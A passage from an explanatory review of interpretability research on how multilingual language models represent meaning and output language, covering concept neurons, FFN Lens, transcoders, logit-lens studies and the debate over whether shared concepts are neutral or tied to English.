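1. They selected the 500 best neurons for a concept, using only Spanish sentences.
2. They set each neuron to its median value on the Spanish sentences that contained the concept.
3. They started the model from a single special token, with no words to suggest a topic or a language.
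4. They generated 100 short texts for each of the 200 concepts and identified their languages automatically.

At step 1,000, the model produced mostly punctuation. At step 10,000, it wrote mainly Spanish, a substantial amount of English, and some Portuguese and Chinese. By step 400,000, the same procedure produced mostly English. One text for "earthquake" began "Strong earthquakes occurred in Japan on Saturday". Neurons selected from Chinese sentences showed the same pattern, but those selected from Swahili sentences never produced much Swahili.

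This is close to a direct test of the fixed-vector argument. BLOOM's neurons have no gate, so fixing their values adds the same vector at every position in a given layer. Late in training, fixing them at values measured on Spanish text about earthquakes led to English text about earthquakes, so the vectors must contain something about the topic that doesn't depend on Spanish words. The result at step 10,000 makes this more convincing. The model wrote mainly Spanish then, probably because of the neurons, since a model trained mostly on other languages would be unlikely to do so by itself. By step 400,000, the neurons no longer had that effect.

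The evidence for meaning is less complete than the evidence for language. Riemenschneider and Frank counted the languages of all the texts but gave only examples of their topics, and some of the example texts are barely grammatical. They also didn't test 500 random neurons for comparison.

The experiment doesn't explain why the output was English, because the paper doesn't report which languages the model writes when its neurons are left unchanged. If most of that text is also English, the vectors may be neutral, with the language coming from the rest of the model. If English becomes more common when the neurons are held at fixed values, the vectors probably favor English. In the four-word model, the directions (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0) could both produce English text about negation when the prompt doesn't specify a language.

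Starting from French or Hindi text would help distinguish these explanations, because the prompt would then provide a source for the language outside the neurons. In a small test of this kind, Li and colleagues changed four neurons in mGPT, and each continuation stayed in the language of its prompt.

Errors in factual recall also suggest that finding a meaning and choosing a word for it are partly separate. In 21.7% of the errors one model made in *Paths Not Taken* (2025), it appeared to have the right answer in English but gave a wrong one in the target language. The model answered 21.3% of the factual questions correctly, but it translated 56.1% of the same answer words when asked directly. *Lost in Multilinguality* (2025) also describes recall as searching for the answer in a shared space and then converting it into the target language. A neuron could therefore contribute the right meaning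 in every language even when the model fails to produce the right word.

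## How promoted words change from middle to final layers

If a model finds a meaning before converting it into a word, the two steps may happen at different depths. In *FFN Lens*, Li, Cao and Liu (2026) looked for this sequence in the feed-forward layers of three models translating single words. About three-quarters of the way through a model, they found words from several languages that share the source word's meaning, and in the last layers they found pieces of the target word. However, these word lists describe what the neurons respond to, so they are only indirect evidence about the neurons' output directions.

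### Working backwards from the target word

The FFN Lens examines the last position of the prompt, where the model is about to write the translation. It treats each layer separately:

1. Multiply each neuron's output direction by its coefficient, and take the dot product with the unembedding vector of the target token. Keep the neurons with the highest results. The number kept is 1% of the size of the residual stream, or 40 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B.
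2. Collect the key vectors of these neurons as the columns of a matrix K. In Llama, they span a 40-dimensional subspace of the 4,096-dimensional residual stream.
3. Project the residual stream r onto this subspace: r_proj = K(KᵀK)⁻¹Kᵀr. This removes every part of r that is at right angles to all 40 key vectors, and to which the selected neurons therefore can't respond.
4. Apply the logit lens to r_proj and read the top five tokens.

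The formula assumes one key vector per neuron. All three models use gated neurons, which have two key vectors each, and the paper doesn't specify which one it uses.

### From "see" to "ver"

The paper lists the words promoted at many layers during the translation of English "see" into Spanish "ver". The layer numbers fit two of the models, Qwen2.5-14B and Gemma 3 12B, which both have 48 layers. The table shows a selection. Entries that look identical differ by a leading space.

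| Layer | Top five tokens |
|---|---|
| 24 | 网络 (Chinese "network"), Harga (Indonesian "price"), Price, Цена (Russian "price"), Precio (Spanish "price") |
| 31 | sight, eyesight, eye, two Hebrew letters |
| 36 | seeing, Seeing, sehen (German), Seeing, see |
| 37 | seeing, vedere (Italian), 見る (Japanese), melihat (Indonesian), see |
| 38 | see, seeing, 看到 (Chinese), see, thấy (Vietnamese) |
| 39 | hacer (Spanish "do"), yapmak (Turkish "do"), almak (Turkish "take"), imati (Croatian "have"), a Hebrew fragment |
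| 40 | Orden, sospe, regres, Orden, receta |
| 41 | Ver, Ver, ver, ver, VER |
| 43 | เว, vé, vä, vä, Vé |

The lists for layers 36 to 38 contain words for seeing in English and six other languages, but not in Spanish. Layer 39 has infinitives of other common verbs, the same grammatical form as "ver". Layer 40 has Spanish words and beginnings of words with unrelated meanings, such as "receta" (recipe). "Ver" appears in layer 41, and the later lists contain smaller pieces of it. In this example, the meaning seems to come first, followed by the grammatical form, the language and then the word.

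The list for layer 24 contains "price" in four languages, although the prompt has nothing to do with prices. This is a reason to be cautious when interpreting such lists.

The translation of English "goals" into German "Tore" follows a similar path. Layer 34 promotes "target" and the Chinese word for an objective, layer 36 promotes "goals", layer 40 promotes unrelated German words such as "Mitarbeiter" (employees), and layer 46 promotes "Tor". But "Tore" means goals in a football match, a sense the Chinese word doesn't have. English "goals" has both senses, so the model may have reached the German word through the English one rather than through a shared meaning.

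### Three stages

Li and colleagues tested the pattern on two tasks. Models either translated single words or filled in a blank in an English definition, such as one describing a fruit that is red, green or yellow, with the missing word in another language. The researchers labeled each layer in the second half of the model by comparing its five tokens with WordNet, a database of word meanings, and used Google Translate for other languages. The table gives the average number of layers with each label when the models translated into Spanish.

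| Stage | Rule for the five tokens | Llama 3.1 8B (16 layers) | Gemma 3 12B (24 layers) | Qwen2.5-14B (24 layers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent translation | Not dictionary words, or words with unrelated meanings | 5.6 | 4.5 | 9.9 |
| Semantic mapping | Synonyms of the source word | 2.3 | 3.2 | 2.6 |
| Self emphasis | Pieces of the target word | 2.4 | 4.4 | 1.6 |

French and the definition task gave similar numbers, and the stages usually came in this order.

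The labels are weaker evidence than their order suggests. "Latent translation" is the label for lists that make no sense, but the logit lens often produces such lists in earlier layers for other reasons. A list can be labeled "semantic mapping" even if it contains only one language. For the translation of "near" into "próximo", for example, Llama's list in layer 27 is "closest", "close", "closer", "nearer" and "nearest", all in English. The labeling rules also don't cover lists of unrelated words from a single language, such as those in layer 40 in both long examples, so a stage that selects the output language could exist without appearing in the counts. Between 36% and 50% of the examined layers have no label.

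Li and colleagues also ran a test that doesn't depend on reading tokens. They measured how similar the selected subspaces are between layers, on a scale from 0 to 1. Two random 40-dimensional subspaces of Llama's residual stream would score about 0.08. When Llama translates "yes" into "sí", layers 21 to 25 all score at least 0.53 with one another, and layers 29 and 30 score 0.82. Groups of nearby layers therefore respond to similar information. The paper identifies the earlier group with semantic mapping, but in its printed Llama examples, words for the source meaning don't appear until layers 26 and 27.

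When Gemma translated English words into Russian, Chinese and Hindi, its answers were more often wrong if no layer was labelled as semantic mapping. The absence of such a layer alone predicted errors with a score between 0.60 and 0.71, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Adding it to a standard measure of the model's uncertainty raised that measure's score by less than 0.02.

### What the neurons read and what they write

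Suppose a neuron in the four-word model has the key vector (1, 0, 0) and the output direction (2, −1, 0), which is a copy of the vector for "não". In a Portuguese text, the residual stream is at (1, −1, 0). The neuron's output favors Portuguese, since its direction gives 5 to "não", 3 to "not", 1 to "cão" and −1 to "dog". The FFN Lens list looks language-independent because the lens keeps only the part of the residual stream along the key vector, (1, 0, 0), which gives "not" and "não" a score of 2 each and "dog" and "cão" a score of 0.

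The neurons behind the list in layer 37 could be of this kind, responding to the idea of seeing in any language and promoting "ver". They could also promote the words for seeing in every language equally. Li and colleagues chose neurons whose output raises the score of one Spanish word, and both kinds would do that. The paper doesn't project these neurons' output directions onto the vocabulary and compare the scores of "ver", "vedere" and 見る, which would distinguish the two cases.

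It is also unclear how much of each list is specific to the selected neurons. A neuron usually needs a large coefficient to be selected, so its key vectors are likely to overlap with whatever is prominent in the residual stream. Other equally active neurons, or the plain logit lens, might produce the same words that mean seeing, but the paper doesn't compare the lists with either.

### Switching off the selected neurons

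Li and colleagues also set the contributions of the selected neurons to zero, one stage at a time.

| Stage switched off | Predictions that changed | Drop in the correct token's probability | Increase in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent translation | 32% | 0.24 | 5,100 |
| Semantic mapping | 62% | 0.46 | 10,700 |
| Self emphasis | 37% | 0.31 | 147 |

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. For a single token, it is one divided by the probability the model gave that token. Li and colleagues conclude that semantic mapping builds the meaning of the answer, while self emphasis mainly makes the model more confident in it.

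Removing these neurons would have done some of this damage whether or not they represented a shared meaning, because they were the ones that most raised the target word's score. The paper reports no control that removed other neurons and doesn't name the model used in this test. Comparing the stages is more informative, because semantic mapping had the largest effect even though it covers fewer layers than latent translation in all three models.

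Perplexity may exaggerate the difference between the last two stages. If a token's probability falls from 50% to 0.001%, its perplexity rises from 2 to 100,000, so a few such cases can dominate an average. The drops in probability, 0.46 and 0.31, are much closer together.

### Detectors and combinators

Bhattacharya and Bojar (2023) had already compared the input and output sides of feed-forward layers across languages in *Unveiling Multilinguality in Transformer Models*. They named the input units "detectors" and the output units "combinators". They ran XGLM-1.7B, a 24-layer Meta model trained on 30 languages, on Czech sentences and their English translations. After each word piece, they recorded the ten detectors with the highest coefficients in every layer.

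Detectors that appeared on these lists only for Czech became rarer in the middle layers. English-only detectors did not, perhaps because the model was trained on 93 times as much English as Czech. The coefficients of individual detectors predicted the language most accurately near the input and the output.

Bhattacharya and Bojar (2024), in *Understanding the role of FFNs in driving multilingual behavior in LLMs*, extended the work to combinators in four XGLM models, comparing English with Czech, French, German and Hindi. They conclude that combinators are mostly multilingual around the middle layers. They measured combinator values, which are the separate entries of a layer's output vector. Each layer of XGLM-1.7B has 2,048 of these entries and 8,192 neurons, and every entry adds up contributions from all the neurons. Two languages can therefore produce similar combinator values without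 using any of the same output directions.

The measures also gave different results. The final layers had the most multilingual combinators in three of the four models when the measure was how far apart translations were. The early and middle layers of the larger models looked more multilingual when combinators were ranked by total activity and the rankings were compared between languages. Total activity favors units that are active on any text. In the first layer of the 2.9-billion-parameter model, for example, the same combinator had the highest value on every text in every language.

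### Transcoders

Much of the recent evidence comes from transcoders, separate networks that learn to imitate a model's feed-forward layers. Because single neurons often mix several meanings, a transcoder replaces them with a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time, in the hope that each will have one clear meaning. For a layer with input x, it computes:

zⱼ = ReLU(aⱼ · x + bⱼ)

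FFN(x) ≈ Σⱼ zⱼdⱼ + c

The encoder vector aⱼ acts as a key vector, and the decoder vector dⱼ acts as an output direction. The numbers bⱼ and the vector c are learned constants. A transcoder predicts the layer's output from the layer's input, whereas a sparse autoencoder reproduces its own input.

In *circuit-tracer*, Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) distinguish per-layer transcoders, which each imitate one layer, from cross-layer transcoders. A cross-layer feature reads from one layer and contributes to the output of that layer and all later ones. It has a separate decoder vector for each of these layers, so it can promote different words in different layers.

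Researchers use transcoders to draw attribution graphs, which show how strongly each active feature affects other features and the next token on one prompt. A transcoder only approximates the feed-forward layer, so a readable list of the tokens that one of its decoder vectors promotes doesn't prove that any neuron promotes the same tokens. Whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce appears in the graph as an error term that nobody can interpret.

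### The opposite of "small"

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one case study, the model completed the sentence 'The opposite of "small" is' in English, French and Chinese.

The three graphs have a similar structure. Early features detect the language, partly from the opening quotation mark. Other features represent small size, whether the word is "small", "petit" or 小, and a group in the middle layers represents the request for an opposite. These lead to features for saying "large" in any language. Later features combine this with the detected language to promote the word for "large" in that language. Of the 27 features in the shared groups, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only ten were influential enough to appear in all three simplified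 graphs.

Lindsey and colleagues then changed one part of the process at a time in the model itself:

- **The operation.** They suppressed the features for opposites and added features for synonyms, which they had found on an English prompt. The model gave a synonym of "small" in the language of each prompt.
- **The word.** They replaced the features for small size with features for heat, again from an English prompt. The model gave the opposite of "hot" in each language.
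- **The language.** They replaced the early language-detection features. The model gave the opposite of "small" in the new language.

These swaps are better evidence of shared meaning than the fact that some features fire on several languages. If the English synonym features had mainly promoted English words, adding them to the French prompt should have produced an English answer. However, the swaps used six times the features' normal strength, although the answer switched at about four times in all three languages.

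The shared features don't all promote every language equally. Some of the features for saying "large" have a stronger direct effect on the English words, and non-English answers depend more on the later, language-specific features. The graph also omits an important step, because the features for opposites work partly by changing what the attention layers attend to, and transcoders don't model that.

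To see how general the pattern is, Lindsey and colleagues measured the share of active features that paragraphs in English, French and Chinese had in common with their translations. The overlap was highest in the middle layers and low at the beginning and end of the model. Claude 3.5 Haiku had more overlap than a smaller model, especially for English–Chinese and French–Chinese. This comparison doesn't depend on selecting good examples, unlike the graphs, which gave the researchers satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

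### Transcoder studies of open models

Hanna and colleagues repeated part of this work on Gemma 2 2B with the Spanish prompt "Hecho: Michael Jordan juega al" ("Fact: Michael Jordan plays"). They found one group of features for basketball and another for Spanish or non-English text. The basketball group spans layers 1 to 21, while the language group lies in layers 17 to 25, the last third of the model.

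Normally, the model continued with "baloncesto en la NBA". Setting the language features to −2 times their original values changed the continuation to "basket for the Boston Celtics". The topic stayed the same and the language changed from Spanish to English, although the switch is only clear from "for" onwards because Spanish speakers also call the sport "basket". This intervention was stronger than switching the features off, and the paper reports it for one prompt.

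*How Do Language Models Speak Languages?* (2026) finds a similar division while studying why models sometimes switch languages mid-answer. It attributes these switches to the process that handles meaning becoming too strong and weakening the one that maintains the language. Fine-tuning a very small set of language-related neurons made the unwanted switches less frequent.

In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025), Harrasse, Draye and colleagues ran the broadest transcoder test so far. They trained small models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, varying the share of English from 20% to 90%. For each transcoder feature, they computed the entropy of its activity across the five languages. In the 12-layer models, the average entropy was low in the early layers, high in the middle and lower again near the end. The share of English didn't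 change this pattern, and in a model trained only on the other four languages, entropy peaked in layers 5 and 6. Llama 3.2 1B showed the same rise and fall. In the four-layer models, the average entropy was about the same in every layer.

Late layers contained features that were active on 50–100% of the tokens in one language. Switching off one language's features and adding another's moved the new language's word much higher in the ranking. Making that word the model's first choice usually required further changes, so these features alone do not determine the output language. The model also relied mostly on language-specific features throughout its layers for words such as determiners, which suggests that content words are more typically processed through a shared meaning.

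As with neurons, the entropy of a feature's activity doesn't show which words the feature promotes. The intervention helps show this for late features because it directly changes the model's output. For the middle layers, the study doesn't count how many decoder vectors promote translations of one another.

Transcoders may also change the structure they are meant to reveal. In a joint report on attribution graphs, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues warn that transcoders can break one continuous structure into many separate features. Their example is addition, for which other research found a helix-shaped representation of numbers but transcoders found something like a lookup table. A transcoder could similarly split one shared meaning into a separate feature for each language. A limit on the number of features encourages the opposite, because one feature shared by several languages uses less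 of that limit than several separate ones.

Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, avoid this problem by changing the residual stream directly. They paired prompts that asked Gemma 3 4B to translate the same sentence but used different language pairs, one of which the model translated well and the other badly. They then copied the residual stream at the last position of the well-translated prompt into the badly translated one, at one of the model's 34 layers at a time. As a control, they copied it from a prompt with a different sentence.

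When both prompts had the same target language, copying from the right sentence clearly outperformed the control only from layer 17 onwards. The choice of a particular non-English language took effect around layer 24, after an earlier default toward English. Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B showed the same order at different depths. This supports the idea that content comes before the final language, but the residual stream contains the output of attention layers as well as neurons. The copied content could also have included words in the prompts' shared target language. Accuracy on a reading-comprehension test jumped from 22% at layer 16 to 71% at layer 17, but this result is similarly ambiguous because the correct answer was a letter from A to D in every language.

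## Whether the shared meaning is neutral or tied to English

Most research on whether a model's shared meanings are tied to English examines the residual stream, as Qian and Scherrer did. These studies give only indirect evidence about single feed-forward output directions, because the stream is the sum of the embeddings and the outputs of the attention and feed-forward layers, and very different neurons can produce the same total.

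Suppose the residual stream in a middle layer of the four-word model is (4, 2, 0). The logit lens then gives "not" a probability of 98% and "não" 2%. A single neuron could have produced this state by adding twice the vector for the English word "not", (2, 1, 0). Alternatively, two neurons could have produced it together, one adding (4, 0, 0), which favors neither language, and the other adding (0, 2, 0), which encodes only a choice of English. In both cases, if a later layer adds (0, −4, 0) in a Portuguese text, the probability of "não" rises to 98%.

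Researchers have defended three positions. The model may work in English and translate at the end. It may have concepts that are shared across languages but closer to English words than to words in other languages. Or its concepts may be neutral, with the choice of language stored separately.

### English as a pivot

In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) argue that models choose the important words in a space close to English. They asked four models to write sentences from open-ended prompts in several languages and applied the logit lens to each word. When Llama 3.1 70B continued a French sentence about a boat, "water", "lake" and "sun" appeared in the middle layers before the model wrote the French words. The grammatical words "du" and "le" did not appear in English first.

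In all four models, the English equivalent of a noun or verb often appeared as the top token in an intermediate layer. In Mandarin text, this happened for 71% of the words in Gemma 2 27B, 69% in Mixtral 8x22B, 55% in Llama 3.1 70B and 41% in Aya 23 35B. However, the lens kept only the top token in each layer, so a state in which "lake" ranks just above French "lac" counts the same as one that contains only the English word.

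This implies that the middle layers' combined contributions usually favor the English word when the model is about to write a noun or a verb. It also suggests that researchers are more likely to find shared output directions for "lake" than for "the".

Schut and colleagues also changed the models' states by adding two vectors, one for a topic and one for the output language. They made the topic vector by subtracting the average state on contrasting sentences from the average state on sentences about the topic. They counted an attempt as a success if the text was coherent and contained the topic word. Topic vectors from English sentences generally worked better than those from the output language itself. They reason that if the space were universal, vectors from every language would work about equally well.

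That follows only if the vectors are equally accurate. A model that learned mostly from English may represent English sentences more consistently, which would make the English vector a more accurate estimate of a neutral concept. English topic vectors also work in other languages, which shows that topic and language are at least partly separable.

Another of their tests supports the same conclusion. They mixed a model's state for "capital of Canada" with its state for the same phrase in Dutch, German or French. Accuracy generally stayed between the accuracies for the two languages, as we would expect if both states contain the same fact plus a separate language part. But the models tended to answer in English, which could reflect either a bias toward English in the representation of the fact or a stronger language part for English.

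### Concepts that lean toward English

The best evidence that the shared meaning leans toward English comes from Wendler and colleagues' experiments on Llama 2. About 90% of the model's training text was English and 0.13% was Chinese. In the main task, the prompt gave four French, German or Russian words with their Chinese translations, and the model had to translate a fifth, such as French "fleur" (flower) into 花. All 139 Chinese test words were single tokens with single-token English translations, so the logit lens could show both words.

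The results were similar for models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. In the first half of the layers, neither the Chinese word nor its English equivalent had a noticeable probability. The English word's probability then rose sharply, and the Chinese word's overtook it only near the end. Wendler and colleagues avoided the tuned lens because it is trained to match middle-layer states to the final prediction, which would have hidden the English stage.

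They also measured how closely the 70-billion-parameter model's states align with the unembedding vectors. Their measure, token energy, is the average squared cosine between a state and all the unembedding vectors, divided by the same average among the unembedding vectors. The table gives the square root of token energy and the entropy of the logit lens's predictions. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so the maximum entropy is about 15 bits.

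| Layers | Entropy | Token energy | Leading language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | about 14 bits | about 20% | none |
| 41–70 | 1–2 bits | about 20% | English |
| 71–80 | low | rises to about 30% | Chinese |

In layers 41 to 70, most of the state had no direct effect on any word. If the model had simply written the English word in these layers, we would expect the state to line up with tokens about as closely as it does at the end. Wendler and colleagues conclude that the model works with concepts instead of English words, but that these concepts lie closer to English words than to Chinese ones.

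Adding a fourth number to the four-word model, set to zero in every token's vector, shows how this can happen. If the residual stream is (4, 2, 0, 20), the logit lens still gives "not" a probability of 98%, ignoring normalization, because the fourth number doesn't affect any token's score. Yet the first three numbers make up only 5% of the vector's squared length. Similarly, the tokens that a middle-layer neuron promotes may describe only a small part of what it writes to the residual stream.

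The lean toward English could also come from the unembedding matrix, if English tokens have a larger concept component than Chinese ones, as in Wendler and colleagues' three-dimensional picture. Tokenization may add to the lean. The English stage was weaker, especially in Chinese, when Llama 2 only had to repeat a word. All the Chinese test words were single tokens, compared with 55% of the French words, 43% of the German ones and 13% of the Russian ones. Wendler and colleagues suggest that the English stage is weaker when the language has its own token for the word.

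### Concepts that survive averaging

In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model can use a concept that doesn't come from any particular language. They first gave Llama 2 7B two translation prompts, one to translate "book" from German into Italian and the other to translate "lemon" from French into Chinese. They then copied the residual stream at the last position of the "book" prompt into the "lemon" prompt, one layer at a time.

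| Layer of the copy | Typical answer |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | 柠檬 (Chinese "lemon") |
| 12–16 | limone (Italian "lemon") |
| 17–31 | libro (Italian "book") |

The copied state thus began to determine the output language at an earlier layer than it began to determine the concept. The model could still have a separate procedure for each pair of languages, such as one that turns German "Buch" into Italian "libro", so this result doesn't show that language and concept are independent.

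To distinguish these explanations, Dumas and colleagues averaged states for the same concept over several languages. If each state is a concept part plus a language part, the average is:

average of (concept + languageᵢ) = concept + average of languageᵢ

The source prompts translated the word for "book" from German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian into various languages. The average of their states then replaced the state at the last token of the French word for "lemon", in a chosen layer and all later ones. The concept survived intact, whereas averaging should have produced a state the model couldn't use if concept and language were inseparable.

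When the replacement used a state averaged over languages and began in any of the first 16 layers, Llama 2 gave the Chinese word for "book" a high probability. This probability was higher than with a state from a single source prompt. Averaging over different prompts in one pair of languages did not produce the same increase. Five other models, including Llama 3 8B and Aya 23 8B, also did better with the average over languages. The models could also write a definition of an averaged concept.

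This is good evidence that the concept can be separated from the input language, but weaker evidence that it is neutral. If every state contains the same bias toward English, averaging preserves it. For example, (1, 1.5, 0) and (1, −0.5, 0) average to (1, 0.5, 0), which still favors "not" over "não". A model that turned every input into the English word "book" would also pass this test, since averaging five similar English representations gives another English representation. The prompt also asked for Chinese, so a slight bias toward English might not affect the answer.

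The result implies that the layers' combined output contains a meaning the model can express in another language. Individual neurons could still favor particular languages, as the negation neurons in Qwen do, as long as these biases cancel out when the neurons' outputs are added.

*When Meanings Meet* (Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues, 2026) compared two sources of replacement states in EuroLLM-1.7B, a model trained mainly on European languages, using 256 pairs of nouns. One source was a prompt that copies English words, and the other was an average over many language pairs that excluded English. If the model used English as a pivot, the English states should have worked best. For Chinese and Russian output, they worked no better than the averaged states, and sometimes worse.

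The comparison isn't perfectly fair, because the English states came from one language pair while the average could cover as many as 42 pairs. More averaging reduces noise, although Dumas and colleagues found no benefit from averaging within a single pair. Körner and colleagues also found larger gains for English output than for Chinese, and larger for Chinese than for Russian. The shared concepts may therefore be easiest to turn into English words.

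Their manual check of the answers also qualifies the finding that averaging improves translation. French "avocat" means both "lawyer" and "avocado". The model answered "avocado" without the replacement and "attorney", the dataset's answer, with it. The replacement also led the model to translate French "tour" as "tower" instead of copying it. Averaging removes meanings and spellings specific to one language's word, so some of the higher scores reflect a different choice of meaning or less copying rather than better translation.

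### When shared concepts arise in training

Körner and colleagues repeated the experiment on 26 copies of EuroLLM saved at different points in training. For most language pairs, the averaged concepts worked at least as well as ordinary translation throughout training, including early on. English-only states and multilingual averages improved at a similar pace, with no sign of a long stage in which only the English concepts were usable.

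This seems to conflict with Riemenschneider and Frank's study of BLOOM, in which concept neurons aligned between languages only gradually. But the first EuroLLM checkpoint is from step 4,000, and the BLOOM neurons were already more than weakly aligned well before the end of training, so a brief stage in which the languages were separate could have come earlier. The two studies also measure different things, and the total output of many neurons can carry a shared meaning before the individual neurons respond to it in every language.

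For the last tenth of training, EuroLLM's developers cut English from 50% to 32.5% of the data and added translated texts, some of which weren't paired with English. After this change, the averaged concepts produced the exact expected word more often, while the share of synonyms stayed stable. Körner and colleagues attribute this to the new translated texts, but the developers also added more high-quality text.

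### How the training mix changes the lean

If the lean toward English comes from training, a model trained mostly on another language should lean differently. In *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?*, Trinley, Nakai and colleagues (2025) compared Aya-23-8B, which was trained on a balanced mix of languages, with Llama 3.1 8B and Chinese-LLaMA-2-7B. Chinese-LLaMA-2-7B is a version of Llama 2 with about 20,000 tokens added to its vocabulary and further training on Chinese.

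When the models translated from English into Chinese, the logit lens showed mostly English in Llama 3.1 until the final layers. In Aya, several languages appeared in layers 20 to 27, including Japanese, which was neither the source nor the target, but English was still the strongest. Chinese-LLaMA-2 showed mostly Chinese in most layers.

The Japanese result may partly reflect characters that Japanese and Chinese share, although the dataset was designed to limit such overlap. English was also the source language in this example, which could raise its probability in all three models. The Chinese result is harder to explain this way, because the original Llama 2 favored English in its middle layers even when its task was to write Chinese.

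Training therefore seems able to shift a model's bias from English to another language. The neurons' output directions may not have changed in the same way, because extra Chinese tokens and new unembedding vectors can change which words an existing direction promotes.

Schut and colleagues' figures fit this account for Aya, which used English least, and for Gemma, which used it most. But Mixtral used English much more than Llama 3.1 did, even though French and German were well represented in both models' training data. Schut and colleagues suggest that smaller models may rely on English more because they have less room for separate representations.

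### A default toward English before the content

Qian and Scherrer found evidence in November 2026 that a push toward English can be separate from the content. They prompted Gemma 3 4B to translate into a language it handled badly, and replaced the state at the last position with one from a prompt that asked for English. They then scored the output from 0 to 100 on its overlap in characters and words with an English reference translation. The table shows how many points each replacement added to the unmodified output's score.

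| What they inserted | Gain at layer 15 | Gain at layer 16 |
|---|---|---|
| State from the same sentence | 8.0 | 28.5 |
| State from a different sentence | 7.8 | 28.5 |
| Average state from many sentences | 5.8 | 31.8 |
| Original state plus one fixed vector | 6.7 | 29.4 |

The fixed vector was the average difference between the states for the two kinds of prompt. It worked about as well as the state from the right sentence, so the switch to English at layer 16 did not depend on what the sentence meant. The content of the copied sentence began to matter one layer later, as in the test with a shared target language. In Llama 3.1 8B, the two stages were less distinct.

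Other widely used languages in the Latin script took effect at about the same depth as English. This fits the earlier experiment on Llama 2, in which Italian took effect before the concept did. Most other target languages took effect several layers later and less reliably. Copying a state switched the output from Khmer to Chinese in 44% of cases, but from Ukrainian to Russian in only 8%.

The copied states came from prompts that asked for English, so the experiment mainly shows when such a request takes effect. It leaves open whether the model passes through an English default when the prompt asks for Norwegian or Chinese. Qian and Scherrer's logit lens readings of unmodified prompts support the same order, but the logit lens biases these readings toward particular tokens.

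The fixed vector makes it more plausible that the sum in a middle layer is a neutral meaning plus a separate push toward English. That push need not come from a single neuron. The full vectors produced English in 76–97% of cases, but when Qian and Scherrer tried to reproduce the switch with small sets of sparse-autoencoder features, the output language didn't change. The push could be spread over many output directions, each making English slightly more likely.

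### Concept vectors and foreign scripts

If meaning and language were fully separate, adding a concept to a model's state shouldn't change the language it writes. In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) made vectors for 1,036 concepts, such as admitting an error rather than hiding it. Each vector is the model's average state on stories that express the concept minus its average state on matched stories that express the opposite. The stories were in English, Mandarin, Russian, Spanish and German.

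In a test published in October 2026, the researchers added 20 of these vectors to Qwen3-8B at layer 18 while the model answered simple prompts in seven languages. The table gives the share of output tokens in a different script from the prompt.

| Prompt language | Strength 0.1 | Strength 0.25 | Strength 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, German, Spanish | 0% | 0% | 6% |
| Mandarin | 4% | 42% | 39% |
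| Russian, Korean, Arabic | 3% | 61% | 75% |

This suggests that the vectors carry some language information along with the concept. But the two higher strengths mostly broke the model. In most language groups, more than half of the three-word sequences were repeats, and only the first-person vector still expressed its concept, by making the model repeat "I". A damaged model may produce the scripts most common in its training data whichever vector caused the damage, and the test did not include random vectors for comparison. At the lowest strength, where the concepts were at least slightly recognizable, little foreign script appeared.

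The concept vectors better measure how closely meaning and language are linked. Both stories in a pair are in the same language, so subtracting one from the other cancels any fixed language component. If nothing else depended on the language, Mandarin stories would give the same concept vector as the others. In the middle layers, the Mandarin vector differed by 9–12% of the vector's length, so the contrast between a concept and its opposite is mostly shared across languages, with a small part that depends on the language. Some of that part may come from different wording in the Mandarin stories, since the difference was already present in the embeddings.

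The tokens that the vectors promote are also evidence of a shared meaning. Although none of the stories were in Korean or Japanese, the vector for cooperation promotes Korean words for "together" and "each other" and a Japanese word for "mutually". For 144 of the Qwen vectors, Scherbakov and colleagues found related words in languages absent from the stories.

Each of these vectors combines contributions from the embeddings, attention and thousands of neurons, so none is a single neuron's output direction. A vector could therefore mix meaning and language even if some neurons supplied the meaning and others the language. Li and colleagues' small test in mGPT addresses neurons more directly, and in that test each continuation stayed in the language of its prompt.

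### Findings that fit more than one position

| Finding | English as a pivot | Concepts leaning toward English | Neutral concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| English words lead in the middle layers | Expected | Expected | Expected if a separate signal favors English |
| Most of the middle-layer state affects no word directly | Not expected | Expected | Expected |
| English topic vectors work best | Expected | Expected | Expected if English vectors are more accurate |
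| Averages over languages still translate well | Expected if every input becomes English | Expected | Expected |
| English states work no better than averages for Chinese and Russian output | Not expected | Expected if the lean is small | Expected |
| A model with extra Chinese training favors Chinese | Expected if Chinese becomes the pivot | Expected if the lean follows the training data | Expected if the separate signal changes |

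Four of the six findings fit all three positions with a plausible assumption. The other two count against a strict pivot, in which the model finishes translating into English before it does anything else, but they don't show whether the concepts lean toward English or are neutral. That difference can disappear in the residual stream, because a meaning that leans toward English and a neutral meaning plus a separate push toward English can add up to the same vector, such as (4, 2, 0). The neurons behind the two sums would have different output directions, so researchers would need to compare the scores that each direction gives to translations of the same word.
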